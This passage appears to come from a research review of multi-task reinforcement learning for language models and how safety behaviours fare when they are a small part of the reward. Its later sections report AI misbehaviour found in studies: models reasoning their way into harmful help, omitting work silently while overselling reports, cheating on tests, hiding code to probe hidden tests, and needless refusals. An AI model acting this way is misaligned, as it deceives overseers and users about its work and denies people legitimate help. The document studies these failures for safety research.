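Training on one task at a time devotes each update to a single task, so tasks don't compete for the same update. But later training can damage what the model learned earlier.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this on their nine tasks by training on each of the three families in turn, for 240 steps each. They tried two orders, each with GRPO and with DAPO. The best of the four runs had a worst-task accuracy of 41.1%, which is about as good as training on all the tasks together with DAPO but below the 46.3% of Multi-Task GRPO. Accuracy on earlier families fell once training moved on, and the size of the drop depended on the order.

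*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's staged training, gives reasons to expect less forgetting from reinforcement learning than from training on example answers. The model learns from its own answers, so it can keep producing and reinforcing old behaviour that is still useful. The reward also doesn't force it to copy one exact answer. According to the report, forgetting should occur mainly when similar prompts carry conflicting rewards, such as when one stage rewards short answers and another rewards detailed steps. NVIDIA therefore kept the prompts in different stages as distinct as possible and ordered the stages from general skills to specialised ones.

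In the follow-up, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a well-chosen order greatly reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it as the number of environments grows. Some stages shortened the model's reasoning, which can hurt its performance in mathematics. Training on instruction following could also make answers less appealing to human judges, while later training on human preferences had little effect on instruction following. They therefore had to change the order, putting instruction following first and repairing the damage afterwards.

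Other groups report conflicting results. Zhu and colleagues got better results from training on tasks in sequence than on a mixture, but later stages made Ding and colleagues' model worse at mathematics. A fixed order therefore needs to be tested for each new model and set of tasks.

### Combining specialists

Another approach is to train a separate specialist on each task and then combine their skills in one model. The simplest way is to merge their parameters, for example by adding up the changes that each specialist's training made to a shared starting model.

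In multi-teacher distillation, a student model instead writes its own answers, and the specialist for each task supplies feedback on every token. A common form of this feedback is:

advantage of a token = ln(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for it)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69, so training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the advantage is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. This feedback doesn't depend on comparing rewards, so the student learns even when all eight answers to a prompt get the same reward. If all eight are wrong, it still learns which steps the teacher would have taken.

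*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on a 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, with code in place of software engineering. Both measured how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each method recovered. The table adds each method's recovery in its worst domain, calculated from the papers' scores.

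| Method | Ma: overall | Ma: weakest domain | Gao: overall | Gao: weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a mixture | 88% | 84% (software) | 49% | 29% (code) |
| Reinforcement learning in sequence | 78% | 57% (mathematics) | not tested | not tested |
| Adding specialists' parameter changes | 86% | 73% (mathematics) | 72% | 53% (instructions) |
| Plain distillation | 94% | 91% (mathematics) | 36% | 23% (instructions) |
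| Distillation with adjusted weights | not tested | not tested | 83% | 71% (mathematics) |

Plain distillation was the best method in Ma and colleagues' study, but in Gao and colleagues' study it recovered less than mixed training or adding the specialists' parameter changes. A likely reason is that the two studies averaged the loss differently. Ma and colleagues' formula divides by the length of each answer, so short answers count as much as long ones. Gao and colleagues' plain version counted every token equally, which left instruction following with about 1% of the total.

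Distillation's advantage over mixed reinforcement learning in Ma and colleagues' study is also small in absolute terms. Distillation raised average scores from 58.2% to 58.4% in mathematics, from 84.8% to 85.9% in instruction following and from 48.8% to 50.4% in software engineering. It also needed far fewer training samples, not counting those used to train the teachers.

Gao and colleagues' best version gives more weight to domains where the student is still far from its teacher, much as a worst-task objective would. They also tried the opposite rule, which raised a domain's weight as its gap closed. Instruction following caught up quickly, so its weight rose from 27 to 91, which made it catch up even faster. Training collapsed at step 74.

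A student and teacher can word equally good answers differently, so a difference between their outputs doesn't always mean a difference in ability. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) therefore sets the weights by comparing how many answers each gets right. Its student started from a merged model and improved on it in mathematics and instruction following, but did worse in code.

The task that needs protection can also depend on the set-up. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), instruction following dominated the student's updates because feedback on it varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics. The student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist until the researchers rescaled each domain's feedback. Most of the gain came from scaling down the feedback on instruction following.

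Distillation also tends to stop near the teachers' level. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student learned four kinds of reasoning puzzle from specialists based on a 4-billion-parameter model. With plain distillation, it quickly approached the specialists' average of about 44.7% and then stopped improving. Mixed reinforcement learning was slower but reached 47.7%. A method that combined the two, using rewards to decide what to learn from the teachers, reached 58.8% and beat each task's specialist.

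### What developers choose

Several developers moved from mixed training to specialist models in 2026. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had a mixed reinforcement learning stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces this stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, cites the "see-saw" effect, where improving one skill makes others worse, as a reason for using several teachers. After distillation, MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks, and its largest shortfall was 2.2 points on an instruction-following test.

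Smaller projects give similar reasons. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports that it was hard to get good results in every domain from mixed reinforcement learning, even with careful balancing. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a phone or similar device, where the skills must share very few parameters. It argues against both mixed training, where updates may compete, and staged training, where the result may depend on the order.

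Specialists also make the work easier to organise, because teams can train them in parallel and a failed run affects only one domain. The drawback is having to keep many large models. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. They can't all fit on the accelerators at once, so the program keeps one loaded and swaps in the others as needed. *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven specialists and switches off the graders during distillation, so the student learns only from its teachers.

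NVIDIA has tried most of these options. *Nemotron 3 Super* used one large mixture of tasks, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* combines stages, a mixture and distillation. Its instruction-following stage is followed by a mixed stage of about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. The developers grouped these tasks because training on them together did not lower scores on any benchmark they tracked, and because answers to all three take about the same time to generate and check. They then used distillation to recover skills that earlier stages had weakened. For mathematics, the teacher was a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which was already strong in the subject.

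Developers who train specialists still have to choose mixture weights, because the student learns from all the specialists together. *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses equal shares, while *DeepSeek-V4* says that the weights usually depend on each specialist's relative importance. Either way, specialists can protect a skill only if the developer thought to train one for it and gave that specialist enough weight in the final stage.

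## What happens to safety behaviours that are a small part of the reward?

A safety behaviour can be a small part of the reward for several reasons. The training mixture may contain few prompts that test it. This is often true of admitting failure, because nearly every problem in a mathematics set has an answer, so a model that says "I don't know" earns nothing. The mixture may test a behaviour the model already gets right almost every time, such as refusing plainly harmful requests. Or the behaviour may be one criterion in a combined score, as when a coding reward adds a point for secure code to a point for passing the tests.

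A behaviour tested on 1% of prompts supplies about 1% of the update if the model passes those prompts about as often as the others. If the model already passes nearly all of them, the share is much smaller.

### When the model nearly always passes

Suppose safety prompts make up 5% of a batch, and the model passes 98% of its rollouts on them and half on everything else. If training uses GRPO with groups of eight, and the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally large on all prompts, the average safety prompt produces about a ninth as much of the update as the average other prompt, so safety supplies about 0.6% of the total. In a batch of 256 prompts, about 13 would test safety, and only about two of those would give a group with both passes and failures. Safety prompts would have to fill about a third of the batch to supply 5% of the update.

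A small share may do no harm, since a model that passes has little to correct. If the behaviour slips, its updates grow again, so a behaviour that a grader still checks can recover:

| Pass rate on safety prompts | Silent groups | Training share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 85% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 2.3% |
| 0.70 | 6% | 4.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 2.3% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 0.6% |

This correction is limited because the share never rises above 5%. If the rest of the batch pushes hard against the behaviour, the pass rate keeps falling. If the push is weaker, the pass rate settles somewhere below 0.98, where the correction balances the push. Below a pass rate of one half, the correction weakens again, so a model that refuses 2% of harmful requests gets as little signal as one that refuses 98%.

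Recovery also requires a reward that favours the behaviour. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model that reported a bug had to give an input on which the function fails, and it earned r points if a test confirmed the failure. A model that answered "correct" earned b points without any check, so it could bluff about a buggy function and still earn them. If a bug report succeeds with probability p, honesty earns more on average than bluffing only when p × r is greater than b.

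Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on a logic task with the same structure. When pr/b, measured before training, was above 1, no run ended with honesty having collapsed. When it was 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because practice had raised p. In four control runs, the program rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate, so practice brought no extra reward, and honesty collapsed. A much larger reward for honesty caused the opposite error. When pr/b was 3, two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct functions to be correct.

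Training can't correct a behaviour that no grader checks, and developers can remove a check without meaning to. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a safety method that drops every prompt the model always passes or always fails before reinforcement learning begins, because GRPO learns nothing from such prompts. The researchers trained their 4- and 7-billion-parameter models on 400 harmful prompts chosen from the remainder, plus 220 harmless ones. If a model later starts to fail on a discarded prompt, training can't correct the failure because that prompt is no longer graded.

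### Safety before and after reasoning training

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by training it only on mathematics, science or code. Refusals aren't graded in this training, so any change in them is a side effect of updates made for those subjects.

*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's harmful score rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after it learned to reason from worked examples. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found similar increases across many open models. On 313 harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the versions trained to reason did so 60% to 95% of the time. Some of these versions learned from examples, some from reinforcement learning alone, and some from both.

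The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the same requests, they marked 95% to 99% as unsafe. But their reasoning often included an excuse for helping. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, for example, one model assumed the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed such reasoning. When the researchers regenerated the sentences containing excuses until the excuses were gone, the model's internal signs of willingness to comply no longer rose.

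Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful requests. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised training on worked examples. The results on the largest set, of 1,000 requests, show how much that average depends on the starting model:

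| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics, 7B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Base, 7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Instruction-tuned, 7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Instruction-tuned, 7B | Reinforcement learning on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
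| Instruction-tuned, 32B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Instruction-tuned, 32B | Worked examples (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, 32B | Worked examples (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

After reinforcement learning, harmful answers became rarer only in the mathematics model, which had previously given them to most requests. They became more common in the other four comparisons, but only the increase in the 32-billion-parameter model is clearly larger than chance would explain. Training that same model on worked examples increased harmful answers much more than reinforcement learning did.

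Cho and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged if success and safety are statistically independent across the model's possible lines of reasoning. Training then makes successful reasoning more likely without favouring safe or unsafe answers. If the two are related, the penalty for drifting from the original model limits how much safety changes. The theorem doesn't establish whether success and safety are independent in a particular model, and the 32-billion-parameter result suggests that sometimes they aren't.

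The two studies' results conflict partly because they measured different things. Yong and Bach used a language model to rate harm from 1 to 5 and set the threshold at 2, whereas Cho and colleagues used a classifier instructed to count only unambiguous cases. They also tested different models, trained on different data. Together, the studies show that an ungraded behaviour may survive or collapse, and that a developer has to measure which happens.

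*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, running GRPO with and without safety prompts and rewards. Base models lost substantially more safety without them. The loss was smaller in models that had first been trained on about 200 million extra tokens of documents and reasoning traces, which covered safety and ordinary tasks in the same format. In a 4-billion-parameter model, that extra stage alone cut the success rate of harmful requests from 34.1% to 6.6%, while scores on ordinary tasks rose.

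*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also describes a way to prepare the model in advance. Models trained with its method were at first about as safe as those trained with GRPO, but they stayed safer after further training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. This preparation matters most when another team will do the later training and may not include safety prompts.

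### How much safety data is enough?

Yong and Bach found that a small amount of safety data can be enough. They added 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety, just under 5% of the resulting mixture, to the 1,000 science and puzzle examples used to train one 7-billion-parameter model. The model then refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. The reasoning behind about 37% of its safe answers still contained excuses for helping, but the model no longer acted on them.

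Those were supervised examples, which show the model a good answer whether or not it would have found one. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the model produces, and this can take much more data, as Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) show in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They found that after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, models nearly stopped admitting that a problem had no answer. For one model, the rate of such admissions on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

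They then replaced 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the roughly 40,000 training problems with versions that a language model had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On an unanswerable problem, only that reply earned the reward. Replacing 1% made little difference, but 10% was enough for three of the four models:

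| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable problems: 0% → 10% replaced | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics: 0% → 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model learned to admit failure only from a training mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. The study used Proximal Policy Optimization, which does not compare answers within a group and so has no silent groups, but it still has few successes to reinforce when a model almost never says "I don't know".

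The new habit carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B admitted ignorance on 94% of the unanswerable ones, up from 1% before training. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reasons about the limits of its knowledge. But they didn't test the model on factual questions that have answers, so it might have become reluctant to answer any factual question. About 13% of a sample of the altered problems also didn't meet the researchers' standard, so training probably rewarded some unnecessary refusals.

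A model can pass every harmful prompt by refusing everything, so the outcome depends on more than the amount of safety data. In early experiments for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a model trained only on harmful prompts quickly stopped gaining reward, gave very short responses, and began to refuse harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness reduced the unnecessary refusals while preserving safety. Safety training can also have little effect on other skills. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that accuracy on difficult science questions was 49.2% before safety training, 49.7% after safety training by reinforcement learning, and 47.5% after supervised safety training.

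Adding more safety prompts doesn't help if the model fails nearly all of them. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that half of their groups of eight answers to harmful prompts were entirely unsafe, so those groups gave no training signal. Rewarding variety, which is sometimes done to keep the model exploring, produced a wider range of unsafe answers on these prompts.

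Chen and colleagues steer GRPO towards safe answers by pairing each harmful prompt with a safe example answer and training the model to make that answer more likely. They also drop the rollouts with the least informative advantages and change the reward for harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, the average error over three sets of harmful requests and one of harmless requests was 19.6% before training, 15.5% after ordinary GRPO and 1.9% after the full method. Supervised training on safe answers from the same data reached 4.5%, which suggests that much of the gain doesn't require reinforcement learning.

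Their breakdown by component is less reliable. The reported average error for one version is 2.4%, but its error on the harmless requests was 14.4%. If the average covers the same four tests, it should be at least 3.6%, even with no errors on the other three.

### One criterion in a combined score

Developers often score one answer on several criteria, add up the scores and apply GRPO to the sum. Suppose a model writes eight programs, and each gets one point for passing the tests and one for being secure. Four pass the tests, but one of those four is insecure. The other seven programs are secure. The insecure program and the four that fail the tests each total one point, so GRPO gives them all the same advantage even though they failed different criteria.

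Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose calculating the advantages for each criterion separately and then adding them up. In the example, this more than doubles the penalty for the insecure program:

| Programs | Total score | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that pass and are secure | 2 | +1.29 | +1.38 |
| 1 that passes but is insecure | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
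| 4 that fail but are secure | 1 | −0.77 | −0.62 |

The standard deviation is small for a criterion that programs rarely fail, so dividing security's scores by their own standard deviation gives a rare failure more weight. (GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch, which doesn't change their proportions.)

Liu and colleagues also give a wrong example for their claim that their method can learn from a group in which every total is the same. They take three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on another. The second set of scores is 1 minus the first, so the two criteria's advantages cancel for every answer. Separate normalisation also cannot help with a criterion that every answer in the group passes or every answer fails.

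In tests of software tool use, with five runs per method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The simpler fix, removing the division by the standard deviation, left correct formatting at 0%.

A programming test included a criterion for code that compiles and runs without crashing. This criterion doesn't measure security, but developers can add a security criterion to a reward for passing tests in the same way. Adding the criterion to ordinary GRPO cut the proportion of faulty programs by 4.5 to 10.2 percentage points on four benchmarks. Normalising the criteria separately cut it by a further 0.7 to 2.0 points, so including the criterion mattered much more than how it was normalised.

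Chen and colleagues tried GDPO on safety and found no benefit. Its average error was 16.1%, compared with 15.5% for ordinary GRPO. A likely reason is that many of their groups were entirely unsafe, which leaves nothing to normalise.

Changing a criterion's weight can also have less effect than a developer expects. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, and models learned it first, which reduced their accuracy. Cutting the weight on brevity to three-quarters or a half barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. They ran over clearly more often only when the weight was cut to a quarter.

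Making one reward depend on the other worked better. When answers got the point for brevity only if they were also correct, accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A coding reward could similarly give credit for passing tests only when the program is secure, much like pay for joint success in MacDonald and Marx's model. But a model that rarely wrote secure code would then rarely get any reward.

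Rubric rewards raise the same problem, because they score an answer on several criteria and usually average the scores. Chen and colleagues use a reward model that scores safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmless prompts, the reward is the safety score or the average of all three scores, whichever is lower. Suppose a useful but unsafe answer scores 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for both usefulness and honesty, while a needless refusal scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty. The unsafe answer has the higher average, 0.67 compared with 0.6. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, its reward falls to 0.2, while the refusal still gets 0.6 and an answer that scores 0.9 on all three criteria gets 0.9.

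This scheme also rewards safety alone on harmful prompts. When Chen and colleagues removed the whole scheme, needless refusals rose from 1.2% to 7.8%. They changed both parts at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum.

### Limits instead of weights

The weight on a safety reward determines how much of the other rewards it takes to make up for unsafe behaviour. *SafeDojo* (2026), which is about models that control robots, explains why a fixed penalty doesn't enforce a limit. If a robot earns 1 point for finishing a job and loses 0.5 for causing damage, it still scores higher by finishing with damage than by failing safely.

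A constraint instead states how much harm is acceptable, and the training program adjusts the penalty to keep the model within that limit. The usual rule is:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured harm − limit))

Here λ is the size of the penalty. With a limit of 2%, a measured rate of 5% and a step size of 10, λ rises by 0.3 at each update. Once the rate drops below 2%, λ shrinks, and training can focus on other rewards.

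*Safety as a Budget* (2026) applies this rule to models that answer questions about images. It limits both useful help with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, with a separate penalty for each. A model that refuses everything would therefore meet the first limit but break the second. The harm penalty is proportional to a scorer's estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help, so two unsafe answers can differ in reward. With an all-or-nothing penalty, a group of eight equally unsafe answers would all be penalised by the same amount and provide no training signal, however large λ became.

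The adjustment can also fail if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, the base reward is 1 − q, where q is the probability of harmful help. If the penalty uses the same probability, the total is 1 − (1 + λ)q. Raising λ multiplies all the differences between answers by the same factor, and the division removes that factor, so the penalty would have no effect on those prompts. To avoid this, *SafeDojo* normalises the task reward and the safety cost separately and applies the penalty afterwards, which works when answers differ in both.

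*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm is above the limit. It argues that an adjustable penalty can't guarantee both safety and the best possible reward, whereas a large enough fixed penalty keeps any violation within a known bound. The limit applies to average harm, because a limit on every answer would make training brittle. A model could therefore meet a 2% limit overall while failing on most requests of one rare kind. To prevent that, a developer would need a separate limit for each kind of request, and enough prompts of each kind to check whether the model meets it.

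### A separate reward for honest reports

With a combined score, admitting a failure can lower the model's reward. If the model writes a program that games its tests and the grader doesn't notice, an honest note about it can only lower the score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this conflict between honesty and reward. After the model answers, it is prompted for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

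A model that cheated can therefore earn full reward for its answer and full reward for admitting that it cheated. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it complied. If it had broken instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. Most of these failures came from confusion, for example when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

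In a further test, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, whose scores rose with the weak grader and fell with a stronger one. Over the same period, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI argues that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince a grader. This may not hold for a model that is better at inventing them, and the experiments used relatively little data and computation.

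Confessions also don't improve the answer. A model that skips a security check and admits it has still written insecure code, so the developer or user has to read the confession and act on it.

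## Do deployed models try less on work that is hard to grade?

A confession lists what an answer left out. Without one, users have to find the omissions themselves, which is hardest when neither a program nor a quick review can grade the work, as with research plans, strategy memos and philosophical arguments. There are signs that deployed models put less effort into such tasks, but the most detailed evidence comes from one person's experience.

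### Greenblatt's account

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out and presented the job as finished. In its reports, it often gave a long list of what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or omitted what was missing. The missing parts tended to be the trickier ones, which a program couldn't easily check. In one small research project, he asked the model to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A") and to test some further ideas. It skipped substantial parts without saying so.

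In another case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. It wrote new versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model's report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

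Opus 4.6 left fewer jobs badly unfinished, but Greenblatt saw it cheat more, in well over half of attempts on some kinds of task. He found that models "barely try at all" on conceptual work and writing, and he thinks this has partly separate causes.

Telling the model to be thorough often failed. He added a checklist, then a rule that the agent could stop only after outputting a sentence stating that the checklist was complete. Sometimes it output the sentence before the checklist was complete. Separate reviewer models caught many omissions, but they also accepted bad excuses, such as a time limit that didn't exist. He estimated that tailored prompts and reviews fixed about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another.

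This is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but weak evidence of how common it is or what causes it. Greenblatt often gives models very hard tasks and leaves agents running unattended for long periods, and he expects far fewer such problems in ordinary programming under close supervision. He made no controlled comparison between easy-to-grade and hard-to-grade tasks. The kind of work he did also changed at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes the two models hard to compare. In many of his examples, he couldn't tell how much of the problem was lack of effort and how much was lack of ability.

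### Five possible causes

Greenblatt mainly blames flawed grading during reinforcement learning. He guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail, and for not saying they had skipped them.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a job has one difficult part, and the reward is 1 if the grader detects no fault and 0 if it does. A model that attempts the part succeeds half the time, and the grader detects 80% of failed attempts, so the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the grader detects only 30% of silent omissions, skipping the part earns 0.7 on average. Skipping it and reporting the omission earns 0, because the grader then always detects the fault. Training would therefore favour silent omission as long as the grader detected less than 40% of omissions.

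If the model succeeded 90% of the time, attempting the part would earn 0.92, and training would favour the attempt even with the same poor grader. This fits Greenblatt's impression that the problems are worst near the limits of what a model can do. It also means the omissions could disappear in a more capable model without any improvement in the grading.

Other explanations predict somewhat different failures:

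| Cause | Where the work falls short | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed grading | Parts whose absence a grader would miss | Better graders in training |
| Missing ability | Parts the model can't do even as separate jobs | A more capable model |
| Length penalty | Parts that add little reward per token | A smaller penalty |
| Context limit | Parts that come late in a long job | A larger limit, or smaller jobs |
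| Too little training | Unfamiliar kinds of work, from the start | More practice with a sound grader |

Lack of ability probably explains some of what Greenblatt saw. Opus 4.5 didn't finish removing the old functions even when he explicitly told it to. But it could usually recognise its omissions, since it admitted them as soon as he asked. These admissions are stronger evidence that it could have reported honestly than that it could have done the work, because recognising that a part is missing is easier than doing it.

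Fairly good evidence suggests that context limits play a part. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and after that a program must shorten the history or end the run. Opus 4.5, with a limit of 200,000 tokens, often declared a job finished just before reaching it. Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million, and the problem tended to start at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement between the two models to the larger limit. The limit alone doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 stopped so far short of it, but a habit from training with smaller limits or a length penalty might.

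Admitting that a part is missing takes only a few tokens, so neither a length penalty nor a context limit explains the misleading reports. They also can't easily explain poor conceptual work on short questions. Too little training better explains that poor work, but it doesn't by itself predict that a model will present the work as good.

If models have had too little training on hard-to-grade work, more training on it should help, but if the grader rewards appearances, more training should make the overselling worse. Some people told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was less sloppy and oversold its work less than Claude, but was less competent at loosely specified tasks. He suggests that Anthropic may have trained its models more on hard-to-grade tasks, making them both better at such tasks and more inclined to game them. This is second-hand and speculative, but it is what we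 would expect if the grading were flawed.

A model could also underperform deliberately, but Greenblatt doubts that intentional sabotage explains what he saw.

### How much would an average explain?

Averaging rewards across tasks is best at explaining why hard-to-grade work might get too little training. Developers may leave such work out of training because they have no reliable reward for it, or give it a small weight. The average reward then depends little or not at all on this work, so training does little to improve it, as in Wang and Huang's theory of ungraded qualities, unless practice on other tasks helps.

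The other causes don't depend on averaging. Silently skipping work would earn more than an honest attempt even if the model trained only on that task. Changing the mixture weights wouldn't remove a length penalty or a context limit. Raising the weight of a badly graded task could do harm, because the bad grades would have more influence on training.

A hard-to-grade task can also have a large training share without improving. Suppose a language model grades eight equally good essays, and its scores differ at random by a few hundredths. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which typically makes the advantages as large as those for right and wrong answers in mathematics. The group still updates the model, but in no useful direction. If the grader also scores confident summaries slightly higher, this bias adds up over many groups, while the random differences tend to cancel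 out.

### What later models show

Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70% that by April 2027 the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using models for such work, and about 45% that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts concern tasks as demanding for future models as his original tasks were for Opus 4.6, so better results on the original tasks wouldn't be enough to show that either forecast was right. He thought it very likely that similar problems would persist where experts often disagree and checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.

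Most tests since then have measured success rather than effort. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. These could be failures of judgement rather than effort.

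In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of public models, reported progress on hard-to-score tasks too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

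OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America. But METR's tasks were both easier to do and simpler to check, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of grading. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives OpenAI's results by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Developers can usually test inference code by running it, so grading difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for those failures.

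Models' abilities were already uneven in March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found much lower performance on "messier", less structured tasks. A later analysis of METR's transcripts, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, tested several explanations of why agents are much stronger at some tasks than others and found little or no support for any of them. It attributes the lack of support mostly to limits of the data and method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on several measures, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

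The clearest later evidence on honest completion comes from software tasks. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that prompts and other details of the set-up can affect the rate. These tasks had automatic scores, so making work look successful isn't confined to hard-to-grade tasks.

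None of these results shows whether a model tries less because work is hard to grade. A direct test would keep difficulty fixed and vary only how easily a grader can check the work. For example, researchers could give an agent a job with 20 parts that take skilled people about equally long, and write automatic tests for only ten of them. Experts would check all 20 parts and compare the work with the agent's own report. The researchers would then give the agent each missing part as a separate job. If it could do those parts alone, lack of ability would not explain why they were missing, but the researchers would still need to vary the order of the parts to rule out context limits. METR's *Research Update* (2025) is a precedent for part of this design, since it compared automatic scoring of agents' code with a full human review.

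### Why safety research could suffer more

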